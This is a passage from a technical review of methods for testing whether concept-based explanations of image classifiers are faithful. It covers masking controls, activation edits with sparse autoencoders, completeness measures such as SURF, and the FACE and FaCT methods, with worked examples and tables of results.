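Even a perfect inpainting shows only the difference between the original content and its replacement. Replacing a beak with sky and replacing it with another bird's beak answer different questions, because the first tests whether the network needs a beak and the second whether it needs this kind of beak. With $m$ replacements $r_1, \dots, r_m$ for region $R$, the average effect is

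$$\Delta_R = f_c(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_c(x_{R \leftarrow r_j}) ,$$

where $x_{R \leftarrow r_j}$ is the image with $r_j$ in the region's place. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one odd replacement, but the investigator still has to say where the replacements came from.

#### Layer masking

Layer masking carries the mask through every layer, which keeps the hidden pixels out without filling the hole with a colour. But the network still has to classify a fragment, such as a single car wheel with nothing around it. It wasn't trained on such fragments, so a wrong answer may reflect the unfamiliar task more than the importance of the missing parts.

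Layer masking also works only for convolutional networks. With a vision transformer, one can instead leave out the tokens of the hidden patches. Grobrügge and colleagues cite evidence that transformers are less sensitive to the colour and pattern of a mask, partly for this reason. But a model such as DINOv2 uses some background tokens to store information about the whole image, so leaving out the sky's tokens may also remove information about the rest of the image.

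### Controls of equal area

Neither remedy deals with size. Covering half of a photograph usually does more damage than covering a twentieth of it, whatever the two regions show. The simplest control is to remove other regions $R'$ of the same area from the same photograph and subtract their average effect:

$$\text{excess} = \Delta_R - \operatorname{mean}_{R'} \Delta_{R'} .$$

If removing a bird's head lowers the probability by 0.30, and removing patches of equal size elsewhere lowers it by 0.08 on average, the excess is 0.22. The subtraction also cancels much of the effect of the grey, provided that grey lowers the probability by about the same amount everywhere. That amount may depend on the patch's shape, since a dark patch shaped like sunglasses can look like sunglasses. The control patches should therefore match the original region in shape as well as size. They should also be about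 as close to the centre of the picture, where the object usually is.

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, included a control of this kind. Their network, SEG-MIL-CBM, is a concept bottleneck model, which scores a list of named concepts and computes its answer from those scores. It does so separately for each segment. CLIP selects concepts that suit the image, a detector finds them, and SAM outlines them. The network turns each segment $i$ into a vector $h_i$, then into concept scores, and then into a score $g_{i,y}$ for each class $y$. The total score for the class is

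$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\, g_{i,y} ,$$

where the weights $\alpha_{i,y}$ are positive and add up to 1. A segment's importance is its part of this sum, without the constant that belongs to the class as a whole.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the ranking on 3,000 bird photographs from CUB. They deleted segments by setting their vectors to zero, which avoids grey patches, and recalculated the weights and scores each time. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of images whose prediction stayed the same with only the top segment left, and the percentage whose prediction changed after the top five were deleted.

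| Ranking of segments | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Prediction kept, top segment only | Prediction changed, top five deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.555 | 0.620 | 68.2 | 6.9 |
| Random, same area | 0.497 | 0.647 | 83.3 | 15.7 |
| Similarity scores from CLIP | 0.486 | 0.656 | 84.9 | 17.6 |
| Segment area | 0.475 | 0.657 | 84.8 | 18.3 |
| Class score without attention weight | 0.474 | 0.650 | 83.5 | 19.8 |
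| SEG-MIL-CBM's importance | 0.444 | 0.670 | 90.5 | 22.2 |

SEG-MIL-CBM improves the deletion area by 0.111 over the plain random order. Random segments of the same area already achieve 0.058 of that improvement, so slightly over half of it comes from size, and a study that reported only the random order would have made the method look about twice as good. With only the top segment left, size accounts for about two thirds of the gain (15.1 of 22.3 percentage points). SEG-MIL-CBM still beats every control on all four measures, which is good evidence that its ranking reflects more than area.

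Even removing the top five segments left almost 78 per cent of the predictions unchanged, likely because the segments overlap. If one segment covers the whole bird and another only its head, removing the first still leaves the head in the second.

Setting a segment's vector to zero doesn't fully remove the segment either. The formulas contain constant terms, so a zero vector still produces concept scores and a positive weight, and the segment still contributes to the sum. Dropping the segment from the sum would be cleaner. The network allows this because it accepts any number of segments, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 has no separate segments to drop.

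#### A region can matter under the wrong name

Eisenberg and colleagues also ranked the segments by the weights $\alpha_{i,y}$ alone, ignoring the concept scores. The results were almost identical, with a deletion area of 0.445 and the same figures in the other three columns. The test therefore measures how well the method picks regions, not whether the concept names are right. Changing a segment's label from "red crown" to "long tail" wouldn't affect the result.

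They separately checked the names against the attributes people had recorded for each CUB photograph. Random attributes scored 11.2, names attached by attention weight alone scored 17.1, and concepts ranked by their contribution scored 18.4, so ranking by contribution improved the names only slightly.

#### Deleting the background

In another experiment, Eisenberg and colleagues erased pixels from 1,000 images in Waterbirds, a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The type of bird usually matches the background in the training images, so a network can use the background to identify the bird. The researchers gave the trained network either the segments' combined area or everything outside it, and filled the rest with the image's mean colour.

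Without the background, average accuracy hardly changed (84.1 per cent against 84.7), but accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 70.5 to 78.1 per cent. With only the background, accuracy was above 90 per cent for two of the four combinations and below 35 per cent for the other two, as it would be if the network guessed the bird from the background. The network can evidently use the background when nothing else is available, and the improvement without it suggests that the background also misleads the network in complete pictures. The comparison is imperfect because the network received each complete picture as several segments and each altered one as a single image.

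These experiments measure changes in the final answer. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) instead alters regions of retinal photographs and records how much the scores for concepts such as blood vessels change. Its results bear on the source claim, since a concept's score can depend on the right pixels even if a later diagnosis ignores that score.

### Editing the activations

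Deleting a bird's head from a photograph changes every activation that depends on the head. The deletion can show that the network relies on those pixels, but it can't isolate the effect of the pattern in cluster 8. To test that pattern, researchers can edit the hidden layer and leave the photograph intact.

The edit needs a direction. One can subtract the average of all activation vectors from the cluster's centre and scale the result to a length of 1, which gives $d$. At each position $p$ in the region, one then removes the part of the vector that lies along $d$:

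$$a'(p) = a(p) - s(p)\, d, \qquad s(p) = a(p) \cdot d ,$$

and lets the remaining layers compute the answer from the edited feature map. For example, if $d = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the vector is $(8, 1)$, its strength along $d$ is 7, and the edited vector is $(2.4, -3.2)$.

If the layer ends with ReLU, it can never produce $-3.2$, so editing activations can also give the later layers unfamiliar inputs. A milder edit lowers the strength only to its average outside the cluster. Another option is to copy the strength from a photograph of a different bird, so that at least this value is one the network produces.

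#### A random direction of equal size

Any large change to a hidden layer can disturb the output, so the investigator should repeat the edit with random directions, subtracting the same 7 units along each. In a layer with 2,048 channels, a vector's component along a random direction is typically only about 2 per cent of its length ($1/\sqrt{2048}$). Removing just that component would do almost nothing, which would make cluster 8 look important by comparison.

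Even this control may be too weak. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a random direction may have little effect on later layers. The directions of other clusters are a stricter control. If subtracting the "branch" direction from the head's activations lowers the "hummingbird" score as much as subtracting the "head" direction does, the result isn't specific to heads.

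#### The same edit elsewhere

A second control subtracts the same amount along $d$ at an equal number of positions outside the region. If the network uses the pattern at the head's position, the edit there should matter more. But in some layers this control can't show a difference. ResNet-50 averages the 49 vectors of its last grid before it computes the class scores. With $w$ as the weights for the class, the edit changes the score by

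$$-\frac{w \cdot d}{49} \sum_{p} s(p) ,$$

which depends on how much one subtracts in total and not on where. If $w \cdot d$ is 0.5, subtracting 7 units at four positions lowers the score by 0.29, over the beak or over the sky. The control becomes informative in earlier layers, where later filters combine neighbouring positions.

In a transformer, an edit confined to one region can fail to remove the pattern it targets. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that the patch where a pattern is active often only accompanies the pattern's cause. Self-attention may already have copied the contents of the region's tokens to other tokens before the layer being edited. If the answer doesn't change, it is worth repeating the edit at every position before concluding that the network doesn't use the pattern.

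#### Patterns from an autoencoder

Like clusters, sparse autoencoders provide directions, but they never reproduce a vector exactly. If one replaces the vector with a reconstruction that lacks one pattern, part of any change in the output comes from the reconstruction error. To exclude that part, one should use the reconstruction with all its patterns as the baseline, or subtract the single pattern from the original vector.

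Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used both kinds of edit on a convolutional network that classifies aircraft types. Sharma trained an autoencoder on the network's last stage. For selected patterns, Sharma blurred patches of the image in one test and suppressed the pattern itself in another, then measured the effect on the class scores, the margins between classes and the network's confidence. The results suggest that some patterns matter for recognising aircraft. They also show that some respond to several different things and that the patterns' positions are only coarse. If a pattern responds to both engines and landing gear, suppressing it removes both, so the fall in the score can't be attributed to either one.

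### Suppressing "sand" in a scene

A fall in the score is a vague result, because almost any damage can cause one. A change you would expect from the pattern's name is more convincing. *Module contrib.semseg*, the documentation for the code of one vision experiment, describes a test for such changes. The steps are to record a transformer's activations for the ADE20K scenes, train a linear model to label each patch, find autoencoder patterns that match each class, suppress them, and compare the results for each class before and after.

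The researchers used DINOv2 and an autoencoder with 24,576 patterns. In one example, they suppressed a "sand" pattern in every patch of a beach scene and passed the edited vectors through the network's final layer to the linear model. The model then labelled the sand "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels elsewhere hardly changed. When they suppressed a "bed" pattern, the model labelled the bedspread "table" but still labelled the pillows "pillow". Suppressing a "car" pattern removed the label from a van as well as from the cars, so "vehicle" might be a better name for the pattern.

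The edit applied to every patch, so the unchanged patches serve as a control. A general disturbance of the layer would probably have altered them too. These are chosen examples, and they don't show how often suppression works so cleanly. The researchers also added the linear model themselves, as DINOv2 doesn't label objects on its own. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier trained on these activations depends on the "sand" pattern, but not whether DINOv2 needs the pattern for anything it learned to do in training.

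The same researchers tried this on CLIP's classification of bird species. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" pattern in a picture of a blue jay, the answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "dark necklace" pattern changed the answer from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace. Both changes support the claim that the model uses these patterns and also suggest that the patterns are named correctly, because random damage would be unlikely to change the answer to a species that differs in just the named feature.

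An edit can also improve a model's answers. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), suppressing a pattern for blond hair improved the classification of gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Merely damaging the network would seldom raise accuracy, so this is good evidence that the classifier had relied on the pattern and made errors as a result. Presumably it relied on hair colour because hair colour correlates with gender in those portraits.

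### Information the network doesn't use

A linear model can accurately predict a property from a hidden layer even if the network doesn't use that property. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, one for the length of a bird's beak and one for the presence of water, and the network computes the class score as 3 times the first plus 0 times the second. A linear model can predict the presence of water perfectly from this layer, but changing the water number doesn't change the score. Investigators often skip this intervention and conclude from the linear model's accuracy that the network uses the property, but accuracy only shows that the layer contains the property, not that later layers use it.

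Real networks contain a lot of information that they may not need for a given task. For example, DINOv2's tokens strongly encode their own position, but a version that Pawlowsky and colleagues trained to do without this information labelled objects about as well.

An edit that leaves the network's answer unchanged is ambiguous too, because the information may survive the edit. If several directions encode the presence of a head, subtracting one leaves the others for later layers to use. To check, one can train a new linear model on the edited activations. If that model still detects heads, the edit didn't remove the information, and we learn little from the unchanged answer about whether the network needs it.

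An edit may also remove more than intended. If the "head" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the "beak" direction, subtracting 7 units of "head" also subtracts 4.2 units of "beak". The score for "hummingbird" could then fall because of the beak alone. To test this, one can remove the part of the "head" direction that lies along "beak" and see whether subtracting the remainder still lowers the score.

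## Do the concepts add up to the network's output?

Investigators can also test whether a network uses its concepts by trying to rebuild the network's output from the explanation alone, which doesn't require changing the network or the photograph. They use only what the explanation contains, such as the strength of each concept in the photograph and its importance for each class. If the rebuilt output is far from the real one, the real output depends on something the explanation leaves out.

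### Splitting the class score

ResNet-50 averages the vectors of its last grid into a single hidden vector $h$ and computes the score for a class as $h \cdot w + b$, where $w$ holds the class's weights and $b$ is a constant. This step is simple enough to divide exactly among concepts, as Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, showed. Like HU-MCD, which adopted its decomposition, MCD has a subspace for each concept and one for the remainder. It splits the hidden vector into one part per subspace and multiplies each part by the weights:

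$$h \cdot w = \sum_{l=1}^{n} h_l \cdot w + h_\perp \cdot w .$$

Each term is a contribution to the class score, and $h_\perp$ is the remainder. Apart from $b$, the contributions sum to the score. This property is called completeness.

For example, suppose the hidden vector is (3, 1, 2) and the weights for "hummingbird" are (2, −1, 1). The vector's first number belongs to the concept "head", the second to "water" and the third to the remainder. The contributions are 6, −1 and 2, which sum to 7.

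Doing the same multiplication at every grid position, before averaging, gives a heatmap of each concept's contribution. MCD also draws an activation map, which shows only how strongly the concept is present. The two maps can differ a lot. Over the test images, the positive parts of the contribution maps had an average correlation of 0.45 with the activation maps. In one photograph of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues found concepts that seemed to show windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building and tyres. The first two contributed most to the score, and only the remainder lowered it.

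HU-MCD computes contributions for SAM's segments instead of grid positions. The network processes each segment in a separate masked run, so a segment's contributions sum to the score the network would give that segment alone. The segments' scores need not add up to the score for the whole photograph.

A concept's contribution can also depend on which other concepts are in the set, because the subspaces need not be perpendicular. The vector (3, 1) has a part of length 3 along (1, 0) if the other direction is (0, 1). If the other direction is (0.6, 0.8), the same vector's part along (1, 0) has length 2.25. Making the subspaces perpendicular had a drawback, however. When Vielhaben and colleagues removed concepts from photographs one at a time, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept for the perpendicular versions of MCD. They take this to mean that these versions found only one relevant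 concept.

### Other axes give the same total

The three perpendicular directions (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) could replace the original axes in the hummingbird example. The hidden vector then has strengths 2, 3 and 1 along them, and the weights have strengths 1/3, 7/3 and −2/3. The contributions are 0.67, 7 and −0.67, which again sum to 7. With the original axes, the head contributes most of the score and water lowers it, whereas with the new axes the second direction contributes the whole score and the other two cancel out.

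Any complete set of axes, even a random one, gives the right total, so an exact sum is no evidence that "head" is a meaningful unit or that the network uses it as one. Vielhaben and colleagues nevertheless say that completeness guarantees that the concepts rely on the model's actual reasoning.

The total for one class also doesn't explain why the network chose that class. Suppose the runner-up, another small bird, has weights (2, 0, 0) and therefore a score of 6. The head contributes 6 to both classes, so the difference of 1 between their scores comes from the other two numbers, which contribute −1 and 2. To explain the choice, one has to decompose the difference between the two classes' weights.

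### The size of the remainder

The remainder carries more information than the sum. Vielhaben and colleagues measure how much of the class's weights the concepts cover:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w_\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of the weights in the remainder's subspace. In the hummingbird example, the squared length of the weights is 6 and the remainder's share is 1, so $\eta$ is 0.83. If "water" were not a concept, its weight would join the remainder and $\eta$ would fall to 0.67. For the police van, Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until $\eta$ reached 0.5. Grobrügge and colleagues illustrate HU-MCD with a score of 0.66, which leaves a third of the weights' squared length outside the concepts.

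A random subspace gives a baseline for this score. On average, $d$ random dimensions out of $D$ cover a share $d/D$ of the weights, so 50 dimensions in ResNet-50's last layer would cover 2.4 per cent, and a score of 0.5 would be far above chance. A stricter baseline would use the 50 main directions of all the class's activations, without clustering, to check whether the clustering adds anything.

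A useless explanation can still have a perfect $\eta$. A single concept pointing along the hummingbird weights has $\eta = 1$ and contributes all 7 points, but it only restates the class score. $\eta$ also ignores how active the remainder is in a given photograph. If the hidden vector were (3, 1, 20), the remainder would supply 20 of the 25 points, but $\eta$ would still be 0.83. A report of $\eta$ should therefore include the remainder's contribution to individual predictions.

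### Completeness as recovered accuracy

Yeh and colleagues had earlier defined completeness by accuracy. They record how strongly each concept is present in each part of the image, and train a small network $g$ to turn these strengths back into the hidden layer's activations. The original network's remaining layers then compute an answer. The score is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy from concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{chance}} .$$

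If the network is right 90 per cent of the time, the rebuilt version 70 per cent and a random guess 10 per cent, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. This definition works for middle layers too, and it allows concepts to interact. In an example from the paper, each concept is present or absent with equal probability, and the answer is "yes" when an odd number are present. Knowing all but one is no better than guessing, so completeness is 0 until all of them are included. A method that assigns each concept a fixed contribution would miss this interaction.

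The drawback is that $g$, which has two layers and 500 hidden units, can do much of the calculation that turns the concept strengths into an answer. A person who sees the concepts does not see $g$ and cannot reproduce its calculation. A high score shows that the concept strengths contain enough information to recover the answer, but not how the network reaches it.

### SURF

Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), the measure that Kumar and Ahuja propose in place of deletion tests, leaves out any trained part. They want a surrogate simple enough for a person to follow, and they want it to use everything the explanation shows, including the importances. For class $i$, it multiplies each concept's strength $z_{i,k}$ in the photograph by its importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ and adds up the results:

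$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, z_{i,k} .$$

Two errors then compare the surrogate with the network over all $C$ classes:

$$\text{score error} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i |y_i - \hat{y}_i|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i| ,$$

both averaged over the test images. If the network's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate's are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the probability error is 0.2, although both choose the same class. Kumar and Ahuja use two errors because each can hide something. Averaging over 100 scores dilutes a mistake about the predicted class, while probabilities can look right even when the scores of unlikely classes are badly wrong.

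#### Randomised explanations

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The perfect explanation is the network's final layer, rewritten as one direction and one importance per class. For the hummingbird, the direction is the weights divided by their length, 2.45, and the importance is that length. The hidden vector has a strength of 2.86 along this direction, and multiplying this by the importance gives 7. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions too. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step.

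The test used a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, with results averaged over ten runs. Each cell gives the percentage of images for which the surrogate predicted the same class as the network, followed by the probability error.

| Measure | Final layer itself | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's | 100 / 0.000 | 100 / 0.000 | 3.3 / 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's | 9.0 / 0.865 | 9.0 / 0.865 | 97.6 / 0.125 |
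| SURF | 100 / 0.000 | 97.5 / 0.862 | 1.3 / 0.883 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the hidden vector from the concepts' strengths and passes it to the network's own final layer. It doesn't use the importances, so the result stays perfect when they are random. The measure in ConceptSHAP, the method of Yeh and colleagues, doesn't use the importances either, and it improves greatly when both the directions and the importances are random. Its trained part has about a million parameters here and may be able to extract the class from random directions, but that wouldn't explain why it does so badly with the right ones. Only the choice of class and the probabilities improve, while the score error rises from about 2 to 168. In a version trained to match the scores, agreement stays near 6 per cent throughout.

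SURF is the only one of the three that gets worse at both steps. But even with random importances, its surrogate's top class matches the network's 97.5 per cent of the time, so agreement on the top class is a poor measure of faithfulness. SURF's result in the first column is perfect by design, because the perfect explanation has exactly the form of its surrogate. A person also learns nothing about heads or beaks from that explanation. An explanation can therefore have a low SURF error, or $\eta = 1$, and still be useless, and Kumar and Ahuja recommend pairing SURF with a test of interpretability.

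#### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. CDISCO, the only method not introduced above, finds its directions by singular value decomposition, which is related to principal component analysis. The last row repeats the fully random explanation from the earlier test as a baseline.

| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class (%) |
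|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2 |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3 |

The bottom four methods have score errors at least as large as the random explanation's. The comparison is rough because the random explanation has one direction per class instead of five, but it suggests that these methods lose more than a little detail. ICE and CRAFT still usually choose the right class, so they retain some information about the answer.

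In MCD and HU-MCD, the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the network's output only if the remainder is included. Kumar and Ahuja point out that a user can't interpret the remainder, and the errors they report measure how far the named concepts fall short without it. HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD when both use few concepts but less faithful when they use more, which qualifies HU-MCD's better results in the deletion and insertion tests.

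Part of the error comes from how SURF tests these methods. All of them except ConceptSHAP and the autoencoder find concepts for one class at a time, from images of that class. The "flamingo" concepts come only from images of flamingos, but SURF also uses them to predict the flamingo score for a photograph of a chair. This is reasonable if the explanation is meant to show how the network chooses among classes. If it is meant only to show what raises the flamingo score for an image of a flamingo, one should also report the error on flamingo images alone. The autoencoder's lead may come partly from using the same patterns for all classes.

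The ranking also changes with the task. For predicting face attributes in CelebA, MCD had the lowest score error (2.83, against 3.16 for the autoencoder). Only the autoencoder and CDISCO were suitable for estimating a person's age. The autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. HU-MCD was included only in the first comparison because its masking requires changes to the network.

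#### What pooling hides

SURF uses the hidden vector after the network has averaged it over all positions. If a grid has two positions, with the vector (4, 0, 0) over a bird's head and (2, 2, 4) over the sky, the average is (3, 1, 2). Swapping the two vectors leaves this average and every SURF error unchanged, so a map that places the "head" concept on the sky can score as well as one that places it on the head. A good SURF score is therefore not evidence for the location claim or the source claim.

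SURF also can't test what a middle layer does, because later layers process its activations nonlinearly, so the class score is no longer a fixed sum of them. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the later layers with a linear approximation around the given image, as a saliency map does, but then the contributions add up to the class score only approximately. For a cluster map such as NAVE's, one could instead replace each activation vector with its cluster's average and let the remaining layers compute the output. This would show how much the output depends on differences within clusters, but not how much each cluster contributes.

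### Factorising with the output in view

Two methods from October 2025 make faithfulness part of the design instead of measuring it afterwards. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) starts from non-negative factorisation, as ICE and CRAFT do. Factorisation minimises the reconstruction error, but even a small error can have a large effect on the output. It penalises errors of the same length equally, although in the hummingbird example an error of length 1 along the class weights changes the score by 2.45 and one perpendicular to them doesn't change it.

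FACE therefore adds a penalty for changing the network's probabilities:

$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; P \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert V - ZP \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(V)\,\Vert\, p(ZP)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c} .$$

Here $V$ holds the original vectors, $ZP$ holds the reconstructions, and $p(\cdot)$ is the class probabilities that the network's final layer gives for them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and the probability error is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

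The table shows the average divergence for a ResNet-34. Lower is better.

| Method | ImageNet | COCO | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.359 | 0.596 | 0.212 |
| CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.600 | 0.110 |
| FACE | 0.220 | 0.458 | 0.021 |

FACE minimises this quantity directly, so a lower value mainly shows that the optimisation works. On ImageNet, the limit on the probability error is 0.33 for FACE, slightly below CRAFT's 0.35. On CelebA, FACE's limit is 0.10. The difference between the methods matters more for some classes. When Bhusal and colleagues replaced the activations of correctly classified "train" images with CRAFT's reconstructions, the network got only 40 per cent of them right, compared with all of them when they used FACE's. These figures can't be used to predict how FACE would rank in SURF's benchmark, which did not include it, because FACE rebuilds the hidden vector and SURF does not.

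In exchange, FACE usually reconstructs the activations less accurately than ICE, with a squared error of 0.497 against 0.296 on ImageNet. The user also has to tune $\lambda$ for each dataset. A setting of $10^{-5}$ worked well for ImageNet and COCO, and $10^5$ for the four CelebA classes. FACE finds concepts one class at a time and works only on convolutional networks. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether the penalty makes the concepts harder for people to understand.

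For "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept covers hair and FACE's covers facial features, and the FACE paper concludes that the network relies on the face. But different patterns can preserve the same probabilities, just as different axes gave the hummingbird the same score. Supporting the conclusion would require changing the hair and the face separately and comparing the effects.

### A network that computes with its concepts

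*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) changes the network so that no remainder can reach the output. A sparse autoencoder sits between two layers, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is lost, so it lowers accuracy instead of making a hidden contribution to the output.

For the concepts to add up at any layer, the rest of the network must also be suitable. FaCT uses B-cos networks, in which the basic unit has no constant term and computes

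$$f(x) = (\hat{w} \cdot x)\; |\cos(\hat{w}, x)|^{B-1} ,$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a weight vector of length 1. For a given input, the cosine is just a number, so one can treat the unit as an ordinary weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. A stack of such units is again a weighted sum. The class score is therefore

$$y_c = \sum_k \sum_p m_{c,k}(p)\, z_k(p) ,$$

where $z_k(p)$ is the strength of concept $k$ at position $p$ and $m_{c,k}(p)$ is the multiplier for this image. The same reasoning divides a concept's activation among the pixels of the image. A FaCT map can thus trace a concept in a middle layer back to the photograph without stretching a coarse grid over it. In one example, a "yellow" concept from an early layer supplied 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus".

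These sums are exact, but they do not predict the effect of removing a concept. Take a unit with $B = 2$, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4). The cosine is 1, and the output of 5 divides into contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second input to zero also lowers the cosine to 0.6, so the output falls by 3.92, to 1.08, although that input contributed only 3.2. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested the contributions by deletion. Removing concepts in order of contribution lowered accuracy faster than removing them in the order given by either of two existing importance measures. At early layers, much of the fall came from removing a few concepts that were active in every image, but the contributions still did best when the researchers kept those concepts in place.

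All classes share the same concepts, so the concepts can be used to study cases where the network confuses two classes. When a network classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both classes, and other concepts contributed to only one. Methods that find concepts separately for each class can't show this overlap directly.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3 per cent compared with the original B-cos networks. The explanations are large, because each autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, with up to 64 active at each position. In a study, 38 participants found these concepts easier to interpret than the B-cos network's own channels, but gave some concepts low ratings. A concept's contribution to the score can be exact even if people can't interpret the concept.

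FaCT also explains only networks built this way. If a hospital wanted to know whether its existing ResNet-50 relied on a watermark, it would have to replace that network with a B-cos network, which might not rely on the watermark to the same degree.
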